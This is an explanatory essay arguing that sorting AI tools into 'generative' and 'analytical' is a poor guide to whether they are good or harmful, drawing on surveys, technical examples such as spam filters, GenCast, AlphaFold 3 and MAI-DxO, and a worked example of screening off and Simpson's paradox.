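# Why "generative" versus "analytical" is a poor basis for sorting AI tools into good and bad

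## The view that analytical AI is good and generative AI is bad

In everyday talk, people sort most artificial intelligence (AI) into two kinds, generative and analytical. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, sound, video or code, while analytical AI produces labels, scores, rankings or forecasts. *Understanding Generative AI*, a primer from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, illustrates the contrast with email: traditional AI sorts messages into spam and not spam, and generative AI can write a new message. Many writers call analytical AI "predictive AI". Statisticians draw a stricter line, based on what a system learns about its data, but people who argue about the two kinds of AI usually have the everyday meanings in mind.

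Many people believe that knowing whether an AI tool is analytical or generative is enough to judge it. They consider AI that finds tumors or forecasts storms good, and AI that produces essays or pictures bad. Acting on this belief, some people refuse to use generative tools and some organizations ban them. Some researchers who study the harms of AI hold the opposite view, that analytical AI is the worse of the two.

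A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, usually against a large set of examples, until the outputs are right often enough to be useful. A technique is how developers build and train a system, as distinct from what people use it for. The everyday definitions of "generative" and "analytical" describe only a system's output, although the words sound like names for techniques.

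If the distinction between generative and analytical AI sorts tools badly, there are five main alternatives. Deployment context is who uses a tool, on whom, for what decision, with what checks and with what consequences if it is wrong. Scale is how many people and decisions one tool reaches, and how uniformly. Scope is the range of tasks a tool can do and how freely it can act without a person. Transparency is how easily users, affected people and outsiders can find out that someone is using a tool, how it works and how well it works. Ownership is who controls a tool, its objective and its data, and who receives the gains.

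### A label from business writing

The phrase "analytical AI" comes out of business writing, where it carried no moral charge at all. In Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, an essay from September 2022, the venture capital firm gave the name to software that spots fraud and spam, estimates when a delivery will arrive or predicts which TikTok video to show next. Machines had been good at that sort of thing for years, and the news was that they could now write, code and draw as well. (TikTok's recommender is probably not what people have in mind when they call analytical AI the good kind.)

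Two years later Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Peter High, a business strategist, discussed the term more fully in *How Gen AI and Analytical AI Differ* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). They worried that executives who had discovered AI through ChatGPT would neglect the older kind, which many companies had long used. The blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger summarizes their comparison. Analytical AI mostly works on structured data, meaning rows and columns of numbers, and most often learns from past cases with known outcomes. Its financial returns come from better demand forecasts, leaner inventories and fraud detection. Generative AI works on text, images and other loosely structured material, and its returns come from making content cheaper to produce. Davenport and High told companies to pick whichever kind fits the use, and expected many uses to combine both.

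Davenport ranked the two by money, telling the interviewer in SiliconANGLE's *From insights to impact* (2025) that analytical AI is "a bit more likely to make money for organizations" because firms use it for things like pricing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Analytical AI* presents the two as complementary. In its call center example, a chatbot speeds up the calls, and an analytical system works out the best time to contact each customer and the best offer to make. None of these writers treats either kind of AI as wrong.

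### The case for the view

The distinction between analytical and generative AI is used in business, but on internet forums it has also become a value judgment. A typical forum comment reads "analytical AI is great", "generative AI is cancer". Others in the same discussion were less sure that analytical AI is great. One would not trust an AI to identify edible mushrooms, and another had heard of a model that came to associate rulers with cancer because photographs of known tumors nearly always included a ruler for scale.

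Companies have taken the position too. The maker of Procreate, a popular drawing app for the iPad, came out against generative AI in August 2024. Competitors such as Adobe were rapidly building it into their products at the time (MacRumors, 2024). Procreate's statement, *AI is not our future*, calls machine learning (software that learns from examples) "a compelling technology with a lot of merit", but says generative AI is "built on a foundation of theft" and strips the humanity out of creative work. Procreate sells to artists, so the position is also good marketing, but that doesn't make it insincere or wrong. The two complaints are of different kinds. The one about humanity concerns the output, since a machine now makes what a person used to make. The one about theft concerns where the training data came from, and a company could also take data without permission to build a system that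 only produces scores.

The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell makes the strongest argument for this view in *Generative AI hype distracts us from AI’s more important breakthroughs* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). She argues that a predictive system only has to pick the right answer from a finite set of known ones, while a request for an essay or a picture has no such set. This matters a great deal for safety, because people can count errors when the set of answers is finite. A hospital can run a tumor detector on a thousand old scans with confirmed diagnoses and find out how often it misses a tumor, but nobody can write out in advance the right answer to everything people might ask a chatbot. Mitchell adds that predictive systems use less energy, can credit their sources, and are the ones that save lives.

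All of these are real considerations, but most have little to do with whether a tool is generative or analytical. Energy use depends heavily on a model's size and how often people run it. Credit depends on whether developers keep track of whose work they used. Whether a tool saves lives depends on what people use it for.

The point about known answers holds for only some analytical tasks. When a model examines a scan, the tumor is either there or not, and a biopsy can settle the question. Whether a defendant will commit another crime also has only two possible answers, but neither is true yet when the model gives its score. If the court then keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. So even when a task has few possible answers, it can be hard to choose the right one or to find out that the choice was wrong.

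Mitchell's opening example, a 2022 concert at which Paul McCartney sang with John Lennon, is also hard to classify as analytical or generative. Engineers had used AI to separate Lennon's voice and image from a 1969 recording and restore them, and the output was sound and video.

### The opposite ranking

The Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) disagree. In *AI Snake Oil*, they ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are bad for the environment, without noticing that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think "AI" is a similarly broad word, and they propose discussing generative and predictive AI separately.

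Narayanan and Kapoor consider generative AI products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse, but they are "cautiously optimistic" that the technology will make people's lives better in the long run. Predictive AI, they write, "often does not work at all". Their examples are hiring software that supposedly reads an applicant's personality from a thirty-second video, risk scores for people awaiting trial, and a tool that estimated how long a Medicare patient would need care. In an interview for Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan adds that chatbots get the headlines and policymakers' attention, while predictive systems invisibly make "massively consequential decisions" about people.

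Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect predictive AI to improve much, partly because the data lacks relevant information. Suppose three defendants have the same age, number of past offenses and family history, so the software gives them the same score. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime, but the data doesn't record these differences. People also respond to the predictions. A proposed system for allocating kidneys would have favored patients likely to live longest after a transplant. This would have rewarded people whose kidneys failed young, weakening the incentive to look after one's kidneys. Patients and doctors involved in the design noticed the problem, and the planners dropped the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor go as far as writing that predictive AI "will likely never work", a line quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles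 AI hype*.

*AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, overstates the case against predictive AI. Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, reexamines one of the book's main pieces of evidence, a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes from a long-running study of American families. The best models explained about 20% of the variation between families for two outcomes, children's school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a coin flip. Collins points out that even 20% is useful. If a school wanted to find the tenth of its students who most needed help, picking at random would find 10% of them, and a model that good would find close to 30%. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, argues that predictive AI should be compared with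 human judges and managers, who are also biased and inconsistent, and thinks the software usually does better.

Both replies seem right about accuracy, though a model that finds 30% of the students who need help misses the other 70%. How bad that is depends on whether the school is offering free tutoring or deciding whom to expel.

Careful people rank the two categories in opposite orders mostly because they have different tools in mind. In the chapter summaries on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor define predictive AI by its use on people, such as predicting whether a defendant will fail to show up for trial or a student will drop out of college. They say that weather prediction has made consistent progress, but argue that this progress can't carry over to predicting individuals' lives, the success of books and films, or pandemics. They treat image recognition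 as another loosely related technology, separate from both generative and predictive AI. So they are not criticizing storm forecasts and tumor detectors, the popular view's main examples of good AI, and people who call analytical AI great are not praising bail scores or video interviews.

Generative AI also covers very different tools. Procreate has in mind image generators trained on artists' work. Narayanan and Kapoor, as Collins reports, are thinking mostly of help for programmers, scientists and office workers, though they too count the misappropriation of creative labor among the risks. A person could consistently admire storm forecasts, tumor detectors and coding assistants while objecting to bail scores and to image generators built on unlicensed art. That person would approve of some tools in each category and object to others.

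### What the public accepts

Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 52% of US respondents in a recent Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. But many people think of generative AI when they hear "AI". When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots, another 13% named images and videos or generative AI in general, and 1% named medical and health care (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). People who value AI tools for detecting tumors therefore have some reason to want a separate word for them.

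A better test is to ask people about particular uses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked 5,023 US adults about ten uses in June 2025. The last column below was added for this report, since Pew's questions didn't mention techniques or types of output.

| Use | AI should play a big or small role | AI should play no role | Usual output |
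|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% | forecast |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% | label or score |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70% | 15% | label or score |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% | either kind |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% | label |
| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% | conversation |
| Selecting jurors | 33% | 47% | label or ranking |
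| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% | either kind |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% | forecast |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% | conversation |

The top of the table appears to support the popular view. A companion piece, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025), also appears to support it. It found that reactions to learning that AI had a part in things like speeches and songs leaned negative in all seven scenarios, although many people had no opinion either way.

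The lower half of the list is harder to reconcile with this view. Judging whether two people could fall in love is a forecast, like predicting rain, but two thirds of Americans want AI kept out of it. Jury selection is a sorting task and mental health support is a conversation, yet fewer Americans accept AI in jury selection. Kennedy and colleagues interpret the pattern as openness to AI for heavy data analysis and resistance to it in personal matters, which explains the answers better than the type of output does. However, ten items are too few to settle the question, and respondents may have pictured almost any kind of AI. Public acceptance also doesn't show that a use is harmless. In the survey, 61% would let AI help identify crime suspects. Police can use face recognition for this task, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite face recognition for mass surveillance as a case of AI that does harm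 even when it works well.

Pew returned to the subject in June 2026 with a survey of 3,488 adults on health care alone, and here the popular ranking was reversed. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) covers eight tasks. People were most open to AI translating for patients, where its output is new text or speech. 78% were open to this, including 26% who would let AI do it with no human review. They were least open to AI deciding on insurance claims, where the output is a yes or a no. 46% wanted AI to have nothing to do with those decisions, and 5% would let it decide alone. Diagnosis is the use that defenders of analytical AI cite most readily, but 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yam and colleagues conclude that people's openness depends on what is at stake.

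## What "generative" and "analytical" mean, and where the line breaks down

People use "generative" and "analytical" to distinguish AI systems in at least four ways. Statisticians classify a model by what it has learned about its data. Engineers often go by how it was trained, and whether people had to supply the right answers. In everyday use, the words describe the output. Some people go by the tool's use, and call it generative if it helps someone create and analytical if it helps someone decide.

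All four lines usually put a chatbot that writes a poem on the generative side and a program that flags tumors on the analytical side, which is probably why few people notice that there are four. They give conflicting results for an old-fashioned spam filter and for several systems that people cite as examples of the good, analytical kind.

### A spam filter that is a generative model

In the statistical sense, a generative model represents the joint distribution P(x, y) of an input x, such as an email, and a label y, here "spam" or "not spam". The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of email and label. A discriminative model represents only the conditional distribution P(y | x), the probability of each label given the email. Some textbooks call a model generative if it represents P(x | y), the distribution of emails within each label. The difference matters little,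 because multiplying P(x | y) by the overall share of each label gives the joint distribution.

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods for filtering spam, is generative in this sense. Suppose that 40% of messages are spam, and that the word "prize" appears in 20% of spam and in 1% of other mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam and 80 of those contain "prize". The other 600 include 6 with the word. So 86 messages contain it, and 80 of the 86 are spam. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning backward from evidence to cause, does the same sum with probabilities:

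P(spam | "prize") = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.08 / 0.086 ≈ 93%

The method is called "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent of one another once the label is fixed, so each additional word adds one more multiplication. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of other mail, a message with both words scores 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008 for spam and 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006 for other mail, and the probability of spam drops to 57%.

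This filter produces nothing that a user would call content, but the numbers inside it are enough to generate messages. A program could choose the label "spam" four times out of ten and, each time it does, draw words at the rates the filter has learned for spam. The result would be a new spam message generated by the model, though its words would be in no particular order.

A discriminative filter skips those steps. It could look only at the 86 messages containing "prize", find that 80 are spam, and reach the same 93% without learning how common the word is. Logistic regression, a standard discriminative method, handles many words at once by learning how much each should raise or lower the odds, but it can't produce an email. The two filters could still give every message the same score, and a person reading the inbox couldn't tell which one was running. It is hard to see why anyone should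 welcome one and object to the other.

### Writing by choosing from a list

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, looks like the opposite of a spam filter. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

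P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If 1% of messages begin with "you", 10% of those continue with "have", and 2% of those then continue with "won", the probability that a message begins "you have won" is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 50,000. In 1948, long before chatbots, the mathematician Claude Shannon used the frequencies of English word pairs to generate a sentence beginning "representing and speedily is an good". Current models take thousands of earlier tokens into account and produce better text.

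A language model writes by repeated classification. Each factor in the product has the form of a discriminative model, which takes the text so far as input and gives a probability for each possible next token on a fixed list.

That makes it easy to turn into a spam filter. A user can give the model an email and ask for one word, "spam" or "not". If the model assigns 0.72 to "spam", 0.08 to "not", and the rest to tokens that don't answer the question, the probability of spam between the two valid answers is 0.72 / 0.80, or 90%. This takes one step, and the output is a label. Mitchell's test, whether a task has a finite set of known answers, therefore gives opposite results for the same model depending on whether someone asks for an essay or a label.

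Sorting AI tools by how they were trained doesn't give the same groups as sorting them by output, either. Developers train language models mainly by self-supervision, in which the model predicts hidden parts of a text and the text itself supplies the answers. A naive Bayes spam filter needs people to label old messages as spam or not. But BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by self-supervision and doesn't write fluent text. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines generative AI mainly by self-supervision and the lack of a specific task, and mentions BERT as an awkward case. Under this definition, a model still counts as generative after a developer has tuned it to make predictions. A language model used only to score emails would therefore be generative, although someone who saw only the scores would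 call it analytical.

### Weather forecasts that begin as noise

Some of the best AI models for forecasting storms and other weather use generative techniques.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a weather model built at Google DeepMind. The model, also called GenCast, is a diffusion model, a type used in many image generators, and its developers connect the type with "generative AI". A neural network starts with random noise and uses the state of the atmosphere now and twelve hours ago to refine that noise in small steps, until it looks like a plausible state of the whole atmosphere twelve hours from now. The software then treats this generated state as the current one and repeats the process. Thirty rounds make a fifteen-day forecast. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and the researchers ran the model 50 times to get 50 scenarios.

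The mathematics is the same kind of chain that a language model uses:

P(next 15 days | recent weather) = product of P(each state | the two states before it)

The main difference is how much earlier data each step uses. GenCast uses the last two states of the atmosphere, and a language model can use all the text so far.

Generating separate weather scenarios can avoid the blurring that comes from averaging possible outcomes. GraphCast, another AI weather model, produces a single forecast, and its developers trained it to minimize the average squared error. When a storm could take either of two paths, the forecast with the lowest expected error is an average of the two, which blurs the storm across the map. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts were blurry, especially fifteen days ahead, while each GenCast scenario was sharp. Averaging also distorts wind speed. If the wind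 could blow at 10 meters per second from the east or from the west, the average wind is zero, even though it's windy in both cases. Wind speeds derived from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low, while GenCast's showed very little of this bias.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event by counting the scenarios in which it happens. If 10 of the 50 bring dangerous heat to a city, the chance is about 20%. A single best guess doesn't provide this probability, which can help a city decide whether to prepare. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of what the city would lose by being unprepared, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5%. In tests on the weather of 2019, GenCast beat the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. The generative technique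 is a large part of why GenCast is good at this kind of forecasting.

Google DeepMind's newer hurricane model, which it published in Nature in August 2026, generates scenarios differently. According to the company's announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), it uses functional generative networks. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain how these work in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. The software draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, which slightly changes how the network processes the weather. Each draw produces a different forecast for the next six hours. Because the same 32 numbers apply everywhere on the globe, the changes fit together, so a storm doesn't strengthen in one grid square without affecting the next. Each step needs one pass through the network, while diffusion needs many. Alet and colleagues' model made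 a fifteen-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, even though it was larger and took twice as many time steps.

The training goal for this generator of imaginary weather is a standard score for grading forecasts. In training, the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each place, and the developers compare them with the actual value y:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees and both forecasts were 18, the score is 2. If they were 18 and 22, the score is 0, because the second term lowers the score when the forecasts differ. Spreading the forecasts as far apart as possible doesn't work, though. The model draws the two independently, so both will often be far off on the same side. Over many cases, the best average score comes from a spread that matches how uncertain the weather is.

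Google DeepMind reports that the hurricane model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. It produced 50 scenarios at a time that year and now produces 1,000 for each storm, partly to catch rare events like that one. Its training data also fit both sides of the distinction between generative and analytical training. Most of the data come from a global weather record, from which the model learns to predict each state of the atmosphere using earlier states, but they also include nearly 5,000 past storms from a database that experts curated.

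These models estimate the future given the past, P(y | x), so the textbook definition strictly makes them discriminative. The same is true of a chatbot replying to a prompt. Researchers call them generative anyway, because y is a whole atmosphere or a page of text and the model can draw new examples of it. In practice, even the statistical distinction has become somewhat closer to the everyday one, which is based on a tool's output.

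### AlphaFold changed technique and kept its job

Biologists use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to study diseases and look for drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the switch from AlphaFold 2, which it calls "non-generative", to a version that uses diffusion. To train the new version, the developers took known structures, shifted the atoms by random amounts and had the network predict the true positions. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step.

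The new technique helped the model handle many kinds of molecule without elaborate rules about chemical bonds. AlphaFold 3 is better than its predecessor at predicting how proteins fit together, particularly antibodies and their targets, and far better than traditional software at predicting how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. AlphaFold became generative in May 2024 and now does the same job more accurately and for more kinds of molecule, so being generative does not in itself make a tool bad.

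The switch brought a problem familiar from chatbots. Abramson and colleagues write that generative models are "prone to hallucination", and AlphaFold 3 sometimes invented tidy, plausible structure in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. They greatly reduced this by training it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which drew such stretches as long, loose loops. The model also usually marks invented regions as very low confidence. The worry that generative AI makes things up is therefore valid even here, but it is a worry about technique, and it applies to a system that most people would count as scientific analysis.

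AlphaFold 3 makes predictions by generating candidate structures and ranking them. In most of the tests, it produced 25 candidates, scored them and kept the highest-scoring one. For antibodies, results kept improving as the researchers ran the model from up to 1,000 different random starting points and picked the best. It would be hard to say which step should determine whether AlphaFold 3 counts as generative or analytical.

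People also can't tell how to interpret a model's samples just from knowing that it is generative. GenCast's scenarios vary about as much as the real uncertainty warrants, so forecasters can estimate an event's probability by counting the scenarios in which it occurs. Abramson and colleagues warn that repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 don't reproduce the range of shapes that a molecule takes in solution. For example, one protein stays open on its own and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

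### A diagnosis from a language model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients, is closer to a chatbot than tools that generate weather maps or molecules are, because it runs on the same models that chatbots do. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests that would tell them apart, the third argues against the leading theory, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

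Microsoft's team tested its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The results appeared in Science in October 2026, and *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main figures. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. Generalist doctors were right in 22% without reference materials and in 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

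The comparison somewhat favors the software, since specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The patients were also simulated. In Nori and colleagues' setup, another language model had the case file, answered questions and made up realistic results for tests the original doctors had never ordered, and yet another graded the diagnoses. Physicians reviewed 508 answers from the model with the case file, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The simulation therefore seems reasonably fair, but, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, it doesn't establish what would happen to actual patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to start investigating this.

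Much of the system's diagnostic accuracy seems to come from the language model itself rather than the panel. In Nori and colleagues' earlier tests, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right with only a short instruction, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it got 79.9% right at $2,397 per case. For o3, at least, the panel mostly saved money. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Science paper, likewise attributes much of the system's improvement to better underlying models, with the best results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

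In this case, a model that could also write poems writes a long series of questions, objections and test orders before it gives a diagnosis, which is a label.

### Six systems against the four lines

The table compares four of these systems with two easy cases. In the second column, "generative" has the looser sense researchers now use, meaning that a model can produce new examples of the kind of data it was trained on.

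| System | Statistical model | Where the training answers come from | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tumor detector | discriminative | people's labels | score | deciding |
| Naive Bayes spam filter | generative | people's labels | label | deciding |
| GenCast | generative | the weather record itself | weather maps, which become probabilities | deciding |
| AlphaFold 3 | generative | mostly structures measured in laboratories | three-dimensional structure | research, including drug design |
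| MAI-DxO | generative | mostly the text itself | questions, test orders, then a diagnosis | deciding |
| Chatbot writing a story | generative | mostly the text itself | text | creating |

Only the tumor detector and the storytelling chatbot get the same label in every column, analytical for the detector and generative for the chatbot. The spam filter differs from the tumor detector only in its statistics. MAI-DxO and the chatbot have the same entries for statistics and training, and could be running the same model, but MAI-DxO names diseases and the chatbot makes up stories.

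The output column is also hard to fill in, because many systems work in stages. GenCast generates simulated weather scenarios, and someone then counts how many include an event to estimate its probability. GenCast's output is content if we mean what the neural network produces, but a forecast if we mean what reaches the public. AlphaFold 3's structures are hard to classify at any stage, because each is both a new arrangement of atoms that the model has composed, like a picture, and a prediction that a laboratory can show to be wrong.

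### Blurred edges and double meanings

A defender of the distinction could reply that nearly every useful word has borderline cases. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but noon is still day, and drivers are right to turn on their headlights after dark. A few systems that are hard to classify shouldn't stop anyone from calling an image generator generative and a credit score analytical.

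The words "generative" and "analytical" remain meaningful despite the hard cases. The everyday definition, which classifies a tool by its output, sorts most products easily, and people can settle the rest by saying which stage they mean.

The main trouble with classifying GenCast or MAI-DxO is that the labels can refer to either technique or use, rather than that their edges are blurred. GenCast is plainly generative in technique and analytical in use. Similarly, a black feather is plainly light in weight and dark in color, and an argument about whether it is "light" ends once people say which sense they mean.

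People can keep using both words, provided that they don't treat a claim about a tool's output as a claim about its technique. Someone who dislikes machine-made pictures is objecting to an output, and has no reason to give up hurricane forecasts because the software behind them also starts from random numbers. A company that calls its hiring software "analytical, not generative" may be describing its output accurately, since the software gives each applicant a score, but customers still don't know whether a language model produced that score.

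## What a category must do to sort good from bad

Suppose people always made clear whether they meant a tool's technique or its output. They would still need a reason to treat either one as a sign that the tool is good or bad. The argument that technique is a poor sign has four premises:

1. A category sorts AI tools well into good and bad only if it matters morally in itself or reliably tracks something that does.
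2. A tool's technique does not matter morally in itself.
3. Technique tracks harm only weakly once people know a tool's other features, such as what it is for and how many people it reaches.
4. People can observe those other features.

If all four are true, technique is a poor basis for sorting AI tools.

The conclusion needs premise 4 because people often have good reason to use a proxy, a feature that stands in for another that matters but is harder to observe. A parent who feels a child's hot forehead is using temperature as a proxy for infection. This is a rough guide, but a sensible one when no test is available. Once a laboratory has identified the infection, the treatment should be based on that result instead. Technique could be a similar proxy for whether an AI tool is good or bad, worth using until better evidence is available.

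People who object to this argument reject different premises. Someone who wants a crude line because everybody can apply it and nobody can argue their way around it rejects premise 1, since they think a category can be good without being accurate. Someone who thinks machine-made art is degrading, whatever its effects, rejects premise 2. People who point to harms that only generated content can cause, such as a fake video of a real person, reject premise 3, as do people who think the generative technique is what lets a tool spread so widely. Anyone who says companies keep the important facts secret, so customers can see only whether a tool writes or scores, rejects premise 4.

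Premise 2 seems the safest. GenCast's forecasts come from the same technique as many machine-made pictures, but hardly anyone objects to them for that reason, and people who find the pictures degrading are objecting to the output. The premise would be harder to defend if it were about output instead of technique, because something may be lost when a machine writes a love letter.

### Rules that catch too much and too little

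In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) summarizes a theory from the book *Playing by the Rules*, in which a rule is a generalization with a purpose behind it. The purpose of a minimum driving age, for example, is to have only responsible drivers on the road. A minimum of sixteen is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it doesn't bar reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has both faults because, read literally, it excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

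Any rule about a whole class of things is likely to give the wrong result in some cases. As the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew explains in a review of Schauer's book, Schauer thinks such cases raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it, but don't make it defective. So critics of the popular view can't refute it just by pointing to GenCast, just as pointing to a guide dog wouldn't show that restaurants should admit all dogs. They need to show that another way of sorting tools would lead to fewer or less serious mistakes.

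Schauer also distinguishes a rule of thumb, which people drop whenever it gives the wrong answer, from an entrenched rule, which they follow even then. Entrenching a rule settles who gets to decide. A police officer told to ticket anyone driving over 55 miles per hour decides only how fast each car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe. Schauer observes that officials who may reconsider their own role in each case will usually give themselves more power. A company that may decide whether its own product is an exception faces much the same temptation. This is the best reason for wanting a crude line, and a school or legislature writing a ban may find it persuasive.

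It has much less force for someone who is just forming an opinion. If a restaurant owner wants to know whether a particular dog is a nuisance, it makes sense to look at the dog. "Generative AI is bad" can work as a rule of thumb for someone who knows nothing else about a tool, but there is no reason to keep using it after learning more.

### Two hundred invented tools

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 generative tools and 100 analytical ones. Some are high-exposure, meaning they are both widely deployed, so they affect many people, and opaque, so outsiders can't check them. Suppose that 40% of high-exposure tools and 5% of the rest do serious harm, whether they are generative or analytical. Suppose also that 80 of the generative tools are high-exposure, but only 20 of the analytical ones are.

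| | Generative | Analytical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure tools | 32 of 80 harmful (40%) | 8 of 20 harmful (40%) | 40 of 100 harmful |
| Other tools | 1 of 20 harmful (5%) | 4 of 80 harmful (5%) | 5 of 100 harmful |
| All tools | 33 of 100 harmful (33%) | 12 of 100 harmful (12%) | 45 of 200 harmful |

Generative and analytical tools with the same exposure are equally dangerous. Generative tools look nearly three times as dangerous in the bottom row, though, and a person who knows only a tool's technique is right to worry more if it is generative.

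Philosophers call this screening off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the term comes from Hans Reichenbach, whose book on the direction of time came out in 1956. A factor C screens off another factor A from an effect E if

P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

Once we know that C is present, learning that A is also present doesn't change the probability of E. In the invented example, a high-exposure tool has a 40% chance of being harmful, and learning that it is generative leaves that chance at 40%. High exposure therefore screens off technique from harm.

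Now suppose an inspector has time to examine 100 of the 200 tools. Examining the 100 generative tools would catch 33 of the 45 harmful ones, while examining the 100 high-exposure tools would catch 40. Choosing by exposure is somewhat better, but it would still be unfair to condemn every high-exposure tool when three in five are harmless. Exposure is useful here for deciding which tools to examine, but the inspector still has to examine them to find out which are harmful.

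If the inspector then had time to inspect 20 more tools, knowing each tool's technique would not help in choosing them. One of the 20 remaining generative tools is harmful, and the inspector could expect to find the same number by picking 20 of the remaining tools at random.

With slightly different numbers, the technique with the lower overall rate of harm can be the worse one at each level of exposure. Suppose that 10 of the 20 high-exposure analytical tools were harmful, and 8 of the other 80. Analytical tools would then be worse at both levels, with 50% harmful compared with 40% of generative tools at high exposure, and 10% compared with 5% at low exposure. Yet overall, only 18% of analytical tools would be harmful, compared with 33% of generative ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an imaginary case in which most smokers live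 in the country, away from dangerous city pollution. Smokers could then get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raised the risk in both the city and the country. So finding more harm from generative tools overall wouldn't settle which technique was worse.

### Evidence that would refute premise 3

The invented numbers show how technique could be a weak guide to harm, but only real data could show whether it is. Researchers could record the technique, purpose, reach, openness to checks and owner of each tool in a large sample, then count the serious harms each caused over a few years. If generative and analytical tools that were alike in the other respects still differed greatly in harm, that would refute premise 3.

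Suppose 36 of the 80 high-exposure generative tools were harmful (45%), and 4 of the 20 high-exposure analytical ones (20%). An inspector who examined all the high-exposure tools would still catch 40 harmful ones, as before. But technique would now be worth knowing, because an inspector with less time should start with the generative tools. Defenders of premise 3 must therefore show both that exposure is a better guide than technique and that technique adds little once exposure is known.

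A convincing study would need far more than 200 tools. With only 20 high-exposure analytical tools in the sample, a gap of 20 percentage points could well be luck. The study would especially need many generative tools with little exposure and analytical tools with a lot, because technique and exposure predict different results for these rarer combinations. Researchers would also have to look equally hard for harm from both kinds of tool. A fake video that spreads online is easy to notice, but a court that jails the wrong person because of a risk score may never find out. If researchers counted only the harms that made the news, generative tools might look worse than they are.

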